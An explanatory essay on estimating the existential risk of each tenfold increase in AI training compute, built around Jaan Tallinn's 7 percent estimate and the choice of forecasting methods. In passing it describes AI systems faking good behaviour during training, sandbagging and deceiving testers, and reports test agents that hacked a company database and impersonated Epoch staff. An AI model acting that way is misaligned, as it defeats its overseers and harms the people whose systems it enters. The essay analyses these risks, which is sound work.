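# Estimating the existential risk of each tenfold increase in AI training compute

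## The claim that each tenfold increase carries a risk of catastrophe

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and later invested in AI companies, estimated that every tenfold increase in the computation behind the largest AI models carries a 1 to 50 percent chance of a "life ending disaster". He made the estimate in *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a 13 April 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He offered 7 percent as a single figure, which is roughly the geometric mean of the ends of his range (the square root of 0.01 × 0.5). He said tenfold increases were happening every 6 to 18 months and the world could probably manage another five or six, after which he thought humanity would be more likely dead than not. At 7 percent each, however, it would take about ten increases for the cumulative risk to pass 50 percent.

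The conversation took place four weeks and a day after OpenAI released GPT-4. A few weeks before the conversation, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn co-founded, had published an open letter asking developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tallinn defended the short pause on tactical grounds, arguing that it would show that companies were able to stop at all, and that if they refused, nobcould blame the refusal on an excessive demand. He was therefore campaigning for a pause when he gave his estimate. He was also an investor in Anthropic, one of the companies he wanted to pause, and an observer on its board, so he had interests on both sides.

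His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked whether humanity had just survived a 7 percent risk of extinction when OpenAI trained GPT-4. Tallinn admitted that hindsight made him want to say no. But given what he knew about GPT-3, and without a close view of GPT-4's training, he did not think he could reasonably have put the danger below 1 percent. This argument supports the bottom of his range, and someone could accept it while thinking 7 percent far too high. GPT-4 caused no catastrophe, but that does not refute his estimate, since a 7 percent risk passes without harm about thirteen times in fourteen.

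### Training compute and two routes to catastrophe

The kind of model Tallinn had in mind is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, a program compares the model's prediction of the next word in a text with the actual word, then adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. Each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. *Training compute* is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days of continuous use. A developer can increase that total tenfold by buying more chips, waiting for faster ones or training for longer.

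Developers pay for larger training runs because these have tended to produce better models. The average error falls along a fairly smooth curve as training compute rises, so a company has some idea how much a larger run will reduce the error, but much less idea which abilities the model will gain. Labenz gave an example of this. In one of GPT-4's published tests, the model must judge whether a bet was wise when the odds were good but the bettor lost. Larger models had been getting worse at this, and then GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly. Developers probably could not have predicted this change from the error curve. Anyone who estimates the risk of the next tenfold increase is guessing about similar jumps in much more important abilities.

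Competition has the same effect. Labenz brought up press reports of an Anthropic fundraising document. According to the reports, the company planned to spend about a billion dollars training a model and thought that companies that fell behind by 2025 or 2026 might never catch up. Tallinn would not comment on the document's accuracy, but said that if it was accurate, it was strong evidence of a race.

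Such a race might lead to an *existential catastrophe*, which is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Tallinn's "life ending disaster" is narrower, since he meant everyone's death.

Tallinn worries most about a loss of human control. Developers select a model for its behaviour, which they can observe, because they cannot yet determine its goals from the numbers inside it. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour, and in the worst case the model has detected that it is in training and behaves well in order to pass. Selecting a weak model with the wrong goals does little harm. But suppose a model becomes better than any human researcher at developing AI, the threshold Tallinn named first. Companies would then hand over the work, and each generation of systems would produce the next. The most capable systems on the planet would soon be built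 without human help, possibly without anyone having consulted a human. Switching them off may no longer work once they can maintain their own infrastructure; in 2026 Tallinn compared this to pulling the plug on COVID. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), distinguishes losing control from dying. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as saying that he *expects* a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that most people *could* then die.

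In a case of misuse, the system pursues a terrible goal because its user wants it to. Around the time of the interview, someone had set up ChaosGPT, a program that ran a language model in a loop with the instruction to destroy humanity. The models of the day were not competent enough to make progress. Tallinn saw some good in the experiment, as an easy way to learn what could go wrong, but he thought the same program running on a "GPT-6" might not be safe. He also thought it refuted the claim that nobody would be stupid enough to give an AI bad goals. As chips become cheaper, more people can train a dangerous model, and thieves can steal one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, adds political dangers to the technical ones: AI that speeds up research could lead to new weapons of mass destruction and to autocracies that AI helps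 to sustain. A permanent autocracy of this kind could count as an existential catastrophe even if it did not kill everyone, but it would fall outside Tallinn's estimate.

### What kind of number this is

Tallinn's 7 percent is a *degree of belief*, a measure of how strongly a person expects something to happen. For example, someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 30 percent should regard 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. After a few hundred days, a weather forecaster's employer can check whether it rained on about 30 percent of the days to which she gave that figure. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction this way, because nobody can run a thousand tenfold increases and count how many end in catastrophe.

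This makes the numbers easy to misread. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains "p(doom)", a term AI researchers use, as a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario from AI. According to Axios' piece on the extinction debate, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but people outside tend to hear it as they would hear Boeing announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before takeoff. Tallinn's 7 percent is not a measured failure rate like that of an aircraft part. The outsiders still have a point, because if 7 percent is an honest best guess, the person who holds it should take it as seriously as any other 7 percent, even without measurements.

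*Expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000 dollars has an expected loss of 100 dollars. Tallinn called humanity's odds of survival bad but the expected value of its future "not bad", because the future would be so good if humanity did survive. He took this as a reason to work on improving the odds. A developer who wants to move quickly could take the same calculation as a reason to go ahead. The calculation doesn't settle which of them is right, or who may gamble with other people's lives.

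Under *deep uncertainty*, informed people cannot agree on the right model of events or on the probabilities to put into it. Anyone can work out the odds in roulette, but experts may disagree about which equations to use for the melting of an ice sheet over two centuries. The next tenfold increase looks more like the ice sheet. Tallinn acknowledged that the danger might be a mirage and that progress might level off until someone found a new method. His range runs from 1 to 50 percent, and other people's estimates go higher, up to the 99.99 percent of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Many people might accept a 1 percent risk for large enough benefits, but hardly anyone would accept 50 percent, so a range that contains both doesn't help with the decision unless there is a good reason to favour one part of it. Whether there is such a reason is the main difficulty with estimates of this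 kind.

### Why per increase

People usually state the risk of extinction per year or per century. That suits comets, which Tallinn mentioned as part of the background risk that nobody can bring to zero, because the chance of an impact grows with the time that passes. With AI, the danger depends on what people build during that time. If each tenfold increase in training compute carries Tallinn's 7 percent risk, the annual risk is about 13.5 percent with an increase every 6 months and about 4.7 percent with one every 18 months, even though the risk per increase is the same. If all developers stopped training new models, the part of the risk that comes from new training runs would drop to zero, however much time passed.

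The *per-step risk* is the probability that one tenfold increase leads to existential catastrophe, given that no catastrophe has happened before it. People decide whether to take each step. Somebody at a company approves the budget for the next training run, and a government can forbid runs above a given size. Tallinn was already thinking along these lines in a 2019 interview with Palladium, *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*. In 2023 he compared training to uranium enrichment. Enrichment takes a lot of energy in a few places, so governments can see it, while the material it yields is harder to track afterwards. Training a frontier model likewise took so much hardware and electricity that only a few organisations could do it, and he considered this one of the lucky features of language models.

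He did not think it mattered very much which company did the training. He said Anthropic had a stronger safety culture than its rivals, but that such differences were second-order compared with the risk itself. Using one range for every developer depends on this substantial assumption, and a company that believes its own precautions cut the danger tenfold will reject it.

The tenfold increase is a more suitable unit for a government than for a company. If one firm gives up a tenfold increase and its competitor goes ahead, the world faces much the same risk and the cautious firm falls behind. Tallinn gave roughly this explanation in 2026 for why the heads of AI companies keep racing while acknowledging the danger. A ban on larger runs also has gaps, because users keep finding new uses for existing models and better methods can produce the same model with less computation. Labenz mentioned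 a recent result in which researchers enlarged a model in stages during training and saved about half the operations. A legal limit stated in FLOP would not account for that improvement.

### Tallinn's later remarks

Tallinn did not repeat the estimate in either of the two long interviews he later gave to the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold. In the first, *Jaan Tallinn* (2024), he gave no probability, but called experiments at the frontier "completely reckless" and objected to the lack of guarantees. During pre-training, the months in which a model takes in most of its data, the data include a great deal about insecure computer systems, as well as text that might prompt the model to simulate an agent trying to break out of the data centre. Tallinn said this was speculation, but that nobody could rule it out. That is a weaker claim than "7 percent", so it is harder to attack. The policies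 he favoured included certificates for the data centres that train frontier models and a global off switch, both of which would act directly on the hardware.

In the same interview, he said he expected new releases to reduce the time civilisation has left, but also to strengthen people's resolve to act, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already done with politicians. If he is right, a tenfold increase that does no harm may make the next one safer, which an estimate that gives every increase the same percentage risk leaves out.

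When Tallinn returned to Manifold for *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* (2026), recorded in late April, Hsu's colleague asked him for his p(doom). Tallinn replied that he tries not to be explicit about it because he does not want a self-fulfilling prophecy. He then said that "80% doomed or something" would be about right in a hypothetical world where he stopped dealing with AI risk and spent his time dancing.

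Tallinn's 80 percent figure covers the whole future, with no end date, and assumes that he has given up trying to prevent the outcome. His earlier 7 percent was for a single tenfold increase, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Six increases would each have to carry a risk of about 24 percent to reach a total of 80 percent. That is well above his old point estimate but comfortably inside his old range, so the two statements are compatible, though a range that wide would be compatible with many other totals. He was no more definite about timing. He expected the decisive developments within "years, not decades" and said that he was not 90 percent sure of any of his claims on the matter.

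Tallinn was blunter in December 2026. When the BBC asked him what could happen if nothing stopped AI from escaping human control, he said he expected "the extinction of humanity within a few years", according to The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human extinction due to AI*. His forecast assumes that nobody acts, and he gave no percentage. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reports that he called for a moratorium on further training while people keep using existing models, the same distinction the 2023 letter had made. He also welcomed the Trump administration's decision to block the release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic had already trained that model by then, and Tallinn had said in 2023 that the training run itself carries a risk.

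## Defining the increase and the catastrophe

The phrase "the risk of the next tenfold increase" doesn't specify what grows tenfold, which disasters count, what would have happened without the increase, or how long a disaster may take to arrive. Two people can therefore both answer 7 percent and mean quite different things. For example, if the Anthropic model that the government blocked had caused a disaster inside the company, people would disagree about whether Tallinn's estimate covered it.

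### What is multiplied by ten

The simplest measure is raw training compute, with no adjustment for better methods. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, and a law can limit it. But a better model does not always need more of it. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released half a year earlier. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, previous GPT generations had each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. Anyone who assigned risk only to increases in raw compute would have assigned no new risk to GPT-5, although it was better than GPT-4.5 at coding and many other useful tasks.

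OpenAI managed this by putting more effort into the second stage of training. *Pre-training*, the word prediction described earlier, used to take about a hundred times as much compute as the *post-training* that follows. Post-training includes *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful behaviour more likely. In 2024 researchers found ways to get much more out of this stage. In Epoch's example, a developer who spends 200 million dollars on pre-training and 2 million on post-training could use the new techniques to get the same performance for 20 million and 2 million. OpenAI probably still spent more in total, because the experiments behind a new model also use a lot of compute.

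*Effective compute* is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a more efficient method counts as extra compute. Suppose a developer uses three times as many operations as last time, with a new method that needs only a third of the operations to get the same result. Raw compute has tripled, but effective compute has grown ninefold, because the old method would have needed nine times the operations to produce a model this good. On a logarithmic scale, that is about half of a tenfold increase in raw compute and nearly a whole one in effective compute. Someone who spreads a 7 percent risk evenly over each tenfold increase would put the danger of this run at 3.4 percent using raw compute and 6.7 percent using effective compute. If methods always improved as fast as raw compute grew, a 7 percent risk per tenfold increase in raw compute would be equivalent to 3.6 percent per tenfold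 increase in effective compute.

Figures from Anthropic suggest that the adjustment can be large. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement by the company that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 therefore took at most a fifth as much compute as Grok 4. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, guesses that methods from 2026 alone give about a threefold gain, though he thinks Anthropic's strongest models exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

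Effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for algorithmic efficiency, probably predicts danger better than raw compute does, but it is harder to measure. The adjustment depends on which test is used to judge two models equally good, and companies keep their best methods secret. A regulator could count the chips in a data centre but would have to rely on the developer to report how efficient its algorithms are.

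Another option is to count only the compute used for reinforcement learning. By one estimate that Epoch cites, developers were multiplying this compute by ten every four months in 2025, so a 7 percent risk for each increase would come to about 20 percent a year. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, thinks these increases achieve much less than the same increases in pre-training. From OpenAI's published charts, he estimated that raising scores on a mathematics test from 20 to 80 percent took 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning, but only 100 times more when a finished model was allowed to think for longer. He also guesses that the improvement between two GPT generations, which used to take 100 times more pre-training compute, would take a million times more for reinforcement learning. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the main charts,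 so his estimates are rough. But if he is right, one tenfold increase in pre-training achieves about as much as three in reinforcement learning, and it would be a mistake to assign both the same risk.

Epoch rates post-training more favourably, and says that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Part of the disagreement may come from what each counts. Ord found that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching a model to use a longer chain of thought, and he counts the compute used to generate it separately.

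This cost arises every time somebody uses the model. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Ord said that a developer who replaces a tenfold increase in pre-training with longer thinking has to pay about ten times as much for each task. A system that would have cost a dollar an hour after two more GPT generations might cost 10,000 dollars an hour instead. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, found this reassuring because the world would at first have too few chips to run the number of copies that a takeover would require. That may not be reassuring for long, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grows 4.6 times in a year, which would mean a tenfold increase in 18 months. An old model could become dangerous because people can run many more copies of it, and an estimate tied to new training runs would leave out this risk.

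Raw training compute over both stages is still the most practical measure for deciding whether to allow larger runs, as long as the estimate also states an assumption about methods. What counts as training compute still needs some care, because a large model may generate the training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI notes that regulations often leave out the compute used to do this. Counting it towards the smaller model could raise that model's total several times over without any change to the model itself.

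### Which disasters count

A disaster could begin before a company releases anything. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, mention two AI systems that hacked into a company's database during testing in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on three events that October, in which agents taking part in an outside evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff but did not reach any private data. Neither case came close to a catastrophe, but both show that a test can bring a system into contact with other people's computers. An estimate that covers only the period after release would leave such cases out.

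An estimate limited to training and testing would help someone decide how well to isolate a model, but it would be much lower than one that includes the years of use, misuse and theft that follow. A company may also do the decisive damage without anyone noticing at the time. Suppose it hands its research over to a new model and nobody dies for years, but by then people can no longer take back control. Someone who checked after two years would record the increase in compute as safe. This is close to the route that worries Tallinn most, so a definition that leaves it out would make the estimate too low.

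The harm also needs a definition. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a chance of around 1 in 10 that AI would destroy most of humanity's potential future value this century. This outcome is broader than Tallinn's event, so checking one estimate against the other requires guessing how much of Ord's risk is extinction.

### What the increase is compared with

A company can say that a rival will train the same model anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent if all five leading developers go ahead, 6.8 percent if one stays out, and 1 percent, from existing models, if all five stay out. The *total risk* is 7 percent. The *marginal risk* is the difference a particular decision makes, which is 0.2 percentage points for a single company and 6 for a government that could stop all five. If each company takes responsibility only for its own 0.2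 points, the five together take responsibility for only 1 of those 6 points.

The evidence gives the company's argument some support, because if one developer stopped, others could probably reach the same level after a delay. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, and Anthropic 1.2 million. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either may have been ahead. Epoch also found that the best models anyone can download trailed closed models by six or seven months in hacking ability.

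But a delay may be useful, and a company's training run also affects its rivals. It can show them that a method works and help them raise money, so the marginal risk should include the danger of a faster race as well as that of the company's own model. A company that thinks it is safer than its rivals might claim that its run has a negative marginal risk because it would displace something worse. Whether that is true depends on how much the run speeds up everyone else. To estimate the risk of the tenfold increase itself, it is more useful to compare it with a world in which all developers stop at the old level.

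### How long to wait

A ten-year limit is a compromise. It leaves time for companies and armies to come to depend on a model, and for someone to steal it or use it to build a weapon. A one-year limit would let people check the estimate quickly, but would exclude most slow losses of control. With no limit, the estimate would have to cover centuries in which other things will matter more.

A window this long overlaps with later increases. If a catastrophe happens in 2034, after three more tenfold increases, it must be attributed to a single increase, or adding up the risks will count the same deaths several times. A sensible rule is to choose the first increase that would have been enough to cause the catastrophe without the later ones. A catastrophe that would have happened even if training compute had stopped growing at 10^28 FLOP belongs to the increase that ended there. Nobody could prove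 afterwards which increase was enough, but a forecaster can still apply the rule when making the estimate.

### How many increases are left

AI companies give few details of their training runs, but outside estimates now exist even for some closed models of 2026. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on about 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 100 days of training would total 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is roughly consistent with Internazionale's figure.

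These figures are still rough. Epoch AI grades the entries in its database as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. With the two weaker grades, the error can be as large as the tenfold increase itself. For Anthropic's strongest models, there is little beyond guesses like Nesov's.

Training compute grew about 48-fold from GPT-4 to Astra, over three and a half years. That is a tenfold increase every 25 months, slower than the 6 to 18 months Tallinn gave. Epoch estimates that training compute for the largest language models from all developers has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold every 17 months. The fast end of Tallinn's range would require compute to grow a hundredfold a year. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer that even tenfold a year was unrealistic.

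Growth in training compute may also slow down. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites an Epoch breakdown of growth since 2018, in which the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, the length of runs by 1.5 and the speed of chips by 1.4. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if they stop. If run length stayed constant, the other two factors would multiply compute by about 2.4 a year, or tenfold every 32 months.

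The supply of chips would allow at least one more tenfold increase. Satariano and colleagues cite a projection by Epoch AI that the number of AI chips in the world will rise from 20 million to about 200 million by the end of 2028. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's if its share rises, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI already used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a larger share could provide at most one tenfold increase. A single site may soon be big enough for a run ten times the size of Astra's. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects that by the end of 2027 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs each month. In three months, the site could provide about 14 times Astra's compute if Microsoft used it for nothing else.

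Power and money make a second tenfold increase much harder than the first. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next model to need 400,000 chips, which Infobae estimates would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. Ten times Astra's chips would need about 3 gigawatts, and a hundred times would need about 30. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for all purposes at the end of 2025. Infobae estimates that Astra's run cost $500 million to $1 billion, so at the same prices the next tenfold increase would cost $5 billion to $10 billion and the one after it $50 billion to $100 billion. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to all its computing in 2026. The second increase depends on cheaper, more efficient chips and growing budgets. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling each year and Anthropic's has been quadrupling.

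If training compute grows 2.4 to 5 times a year from Astra's level, there would be between one and a half and three more tenfold increases by the end of 2030. Two is a reasonable working assumption. Tallinn expected five or six after GPT-4. Astra already accounts for 1.7 of those, so two more would bring the total to just under four. The rest would have to come after 2030 or from a breakthrough in hardware.

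### The question in full

With the four choices made, the question for the next increase is as follows.

> Developers raise the training compute of the world's largest model from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, counting pre-training and reinforcement learning, while methods keep improving at their recent pace. No existential catastrophe has happened before this increase. What is the probability that models trained in this range cause an existential catastrophe that happens, or becomes impossible to prevent, within ten years of the first run at 10^28 FLOP? A catastrophe counts only if it did not require a model above 10^28 FLOP and would not have happened had all developers stopped at 10^27 FLOP while their methods kept improving.

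The per-step risk of this increase includes misuse, theft and loss of control, whether they begin before or after release. It excludes dangers that would exist even if a government perfectly enforced the old limit, such as an old model running on many more chips or a better method used within that limit. Those dangers need a separate estimate.

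## Reaching a first number

No tenfold increase has yet ended in a catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the risk of the next one by counting past cases. A forecaster can judge the number directly, or add up the probabilities of the ways a reassuring forecast could be wrong. She can also assign probabilities to the levels of compute at which danger might begin, or divide an estimate of the century's total risk among the increases. The answers differ by a factor of several hundred, partly because people who use different methods tend to estimate different things.

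### Judging the number directly

To judge a risk directly, a forecaster describes the event, compares it with better-understood dangers, and chooses a number that fits among them. Joseph Miller, an activist with PauseAI, which campaigns against training more powerful models, made such a judgement in May 2024, when he believed OpenAI was about to start training GPT-5. He guessed that GPT-5 was more likely to kill him than an asteroid, a supervolcano, a plane crash or a brain tumour. When a reader asked what level of risk he would tolerate, Miller answered that he would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT, and that this was also roughly his guess for GPT-5.

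He supported the guess with possibilities rather than data. Developers could predict a new model's average error but hardly anything else about it, so the distance from GPT-4 to superhuman ability might be short. GPT-5 might become good enough at interpreting neural networks to rewrite its own. It might also deceive the people testing it, or become dangerous during training, before anyone tested it. When a reader doubted the first two possibilities, Miller replied that he doubted them too, but not with the confidence that 1 in 10,000 would require. His figure therefore mostly reflects how sure he was willing to be, and the same possibilities would support 1 in 1,000 about equally well. Another reader in the discussion put the risk from GPT-5 at about 1 percent, a hundred times Miller's figure.

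The comparisons don't narrow this down much, because they cover different periods. The risk of a brain tumour is much smaller over the next year than over the rest of a lifetime, and Miller did not say which he meant. He also cited Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance that a supervolcano causes an existential catastrophe, but that figure covers a century.

Miller's estimate is also hard to convert because it is per GPT generation rather than per tenfold increase. A new generation used to mean two tenfold increases, so 1 in 10,000 per generation would be about 1 in 20,000 per increase. GPT-5 broke that pattern, so an estimate for the next GPT generation may be of little use for estimating the risk of the next tenfold increase.

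Some direct judgements are stated as expected deaths instead of probabilities. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt guessed that the models of mid-2025 would cause around 50,000 expected deaths a year if companies took no precautions, and said he did not think the risk was existentially high. His guess implies that the chance of extinction was at most about 1 in 160,000 a year, which is what it would be if all the expected deaths came from the chance of everyone dying in a world of 8 billion people. He presumably expected most of the deaths to come from smaller disasters, which would make his actual figure lower.

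When direct judgement fails, it is usually because very few people can feel the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. They know the event is unlikely and pick a round number that sounds unlikely. Miller's estimate and his acceptable-risk limit were the same round number, so one may have influenced the other.

### Starting from a base rate

A base rate gives the judgement a better starting point. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects *reference classes*, groups of past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI in some respect, and measures how often those in each group ended in extinction or something comparable. The average rate is 6.7 percent for cases in which a newly capable species arrived, such as humans reaching new continents, where they soon drove many large animals to extinction. It is about 0.005 percent over fifty years for known threats to humanity,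 such as asteroids and engineered diseases, and 2.3 percent for serious defects in products such as cars and medicines.

Another class contains earlier inventions that people might have found threatening. None of them has wiped out humanity, so Freitas-Groff used a standard rule for events that have never happened. After *n* inventions that did not wipe out humanity, the rule gives a probability of 0.5 / (*n* + 1) that the next one will. A list of seven inventions gives about 6.3 percent, and a list of eighty gives 0.6 percent. These are close to the highest and lowest values he reports for the class, and they differ mainly because of how finely each list divides the history of technology.

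Across all the classes, his probability of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between 0.03 and 4 percent depending on how he combines the figures. Spreading 4 percent evenly over six tenfold increases would give about 0.7 percent for each. These figures cover only extinction. He also estimates that superhuman AI would come to control 5 to 60 percent of humanity's present resources, and suggests that the risk of existential catastrophe lies between the two ranges.

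Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side can choose the class that suits it, such as asteroids for someone who expects AI to be harmless or mammoths for someone who expects disaster. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes fit better than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person needs to defend a high or low number. That is a fair reply, but it makes base rates more useful for examining an estimate than for producing one. His classes also aren't divided into tenfold increases in compute, so a forecaster still has to decide how much of the risk to assign to the next increase.

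### Listing the ways a reassuring forecast could be wrong

A first estimate of the risk from the next model comes from listing the reasons to expect it to be safe, estimating the chance that each is wrong, and adding up those chances. Michael Dickens did this in a 2025 post about the generation of models that would include GPT-6. He was fairly sure that it would be safe, for three reasons. The curves that relate training to ability pointed to a model only moderately better than the last. Current models did not seem to be *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below their real ability), since researchers had caught earlier attempts. And he expected that the next generation would probably not be capable enough to take over the world.

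Dickens thought nobody could be more than 99.9 percent confident of any of these points. He added another 0.1 percent for mistakes he had not thought of. The four 0.1 percent chances of error add up to 0.4 percent, and he concluded that nobody could claim a lower chance that the next model would make human extinction inevitable.

Adding the probabilities is correct only if the errors never occur together. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would still be almost exactly 0.4 percent, but if all four had the same cause, it would be only 0.1 percent. For example, a hidden jump in ability could both make the curves misleading and make a takeover possible.

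A larger problem is that the forecast can be wrong without causing a catastrophe. If the curves are wrong, the next model might be much better than expected but still too weak to take over. Even a model strong enough to take over might not try, or its developers might notice in time. Each term should therefore be multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if that reason is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this probability is 10 percent for a failure of the curves, 10 percent for sandbagging, 50 percent for a mistake about what a takeover requires, and 10 percent for anything missing from the list. Multiplying each by 0.1 percent and adding the results gives 0.08 percent, or 1 in 1,250, which is a fifth of Dickens's figure.

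His argument has a more careful predecessor. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

> P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where the vertical bar means "given". Their example is a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

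In these terms, Dickens estimated P(not *A*), the chance that the reassuring argument is wrong, and treated P(*X* | not *A*) as 1. If P(*X* | not *A*) instead averages 20 percent, his 0.4 percent for P(not *A*) gives the same 0.08 percent, plus any risk that remains if the argument is right. A remaining risk of 1 in 100,000 would add only 0.001 percentage points.

Ord and colleagues also looked for evidence on how often arguments fail. One analysis of biomedical journals estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. That is a lower bound on serious errors, because many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where people have strong reasons to be careful, about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involve the wrong dose. An argument can also fail because its model leaves something out, or because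 the theory behind it is wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. Before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating the Earth, Lord Kelvin estimated that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old.

Compared with these cases, 0.1 percent looks low for an informal argument about a technology that few people understand. Readers of Dickens's post quickly suggested ways a model could be dangerous that he had not listed, such as by continuing to learn on the job or by being connected to software that gives it memory and tools. A 10 percent chance that the reassuring case is flawed, with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if it is, would give 0.1 percent. Raising both chances to 20 percent would give 4 percent. Neither pair of estimates is absurd, so this method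 can produce almost any small number. The chance of catastrophe if the case is flawed is harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw, because it requires imagining that one's own reasoning has failed without knowing how.

Particle physicists have faced the same difficulty in estimating the risk that an accelerator would destroy the Earth. A safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider put the annual risk from one kind of exotic matter below 2 in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculated that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of failure, more than a million times the risk it was meant to bound. The argument did have a gap. It used the Earth's survival of natural collisions as evidence of safety, but nobody could have observed a world in which those collisions had destroyed the Earth.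 The collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed this and closed the gap. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a physicist's spoken remark that the probability of a disaster at the later Large Hadron Collider was below 10^-40, a number too small for any human argument to support reliably.

The physicists eventually found better reassurance by combining arguments, each of which covers some of the cases in which another fails. In a 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, they argued that microscopic black holes would evaporate. Any that did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and charged black holes would already have destroyed certain stars. Stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A developer could similarly argue that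 a new model lacks dangerous abilities, that it would not use them if it had them, and that monitoring would stop it if it tried. If each argument had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong would be 1 in 1,000. But a model that deceives its testers could undermine the first two at once, so independence is much harder to defend here than in astrophysics.

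The correction for flawed arguments matters mainly when the original estimate is very low. Ord and colleagues note that it might change an estimate of 10 percent to 10.001 percent. The correction is a reason to distrust an estimate of one in a million for the next tenfold increase, but not to raise Tallinn's 7 percent, because an error in his reasoning could just as well mean that the risk is lower.

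### Spreading belief over the danger threshold

The two procedures so far make little use of compute. A third starts from the *danger threshold*, the unknown level of training compute at which a model could first cause an existential catastrophe. The forecaster chooses the range in which the threshold might lie, spreads her belief over it, and finds the share that falls within the next tenfold increase. She then multiplies by the *conditional risk*, the probability of catastrophe given that the threshold has been crossed:

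> per-step risk = P(the threshold lies in this step, given that it was not crossed earlier) × conditional risk

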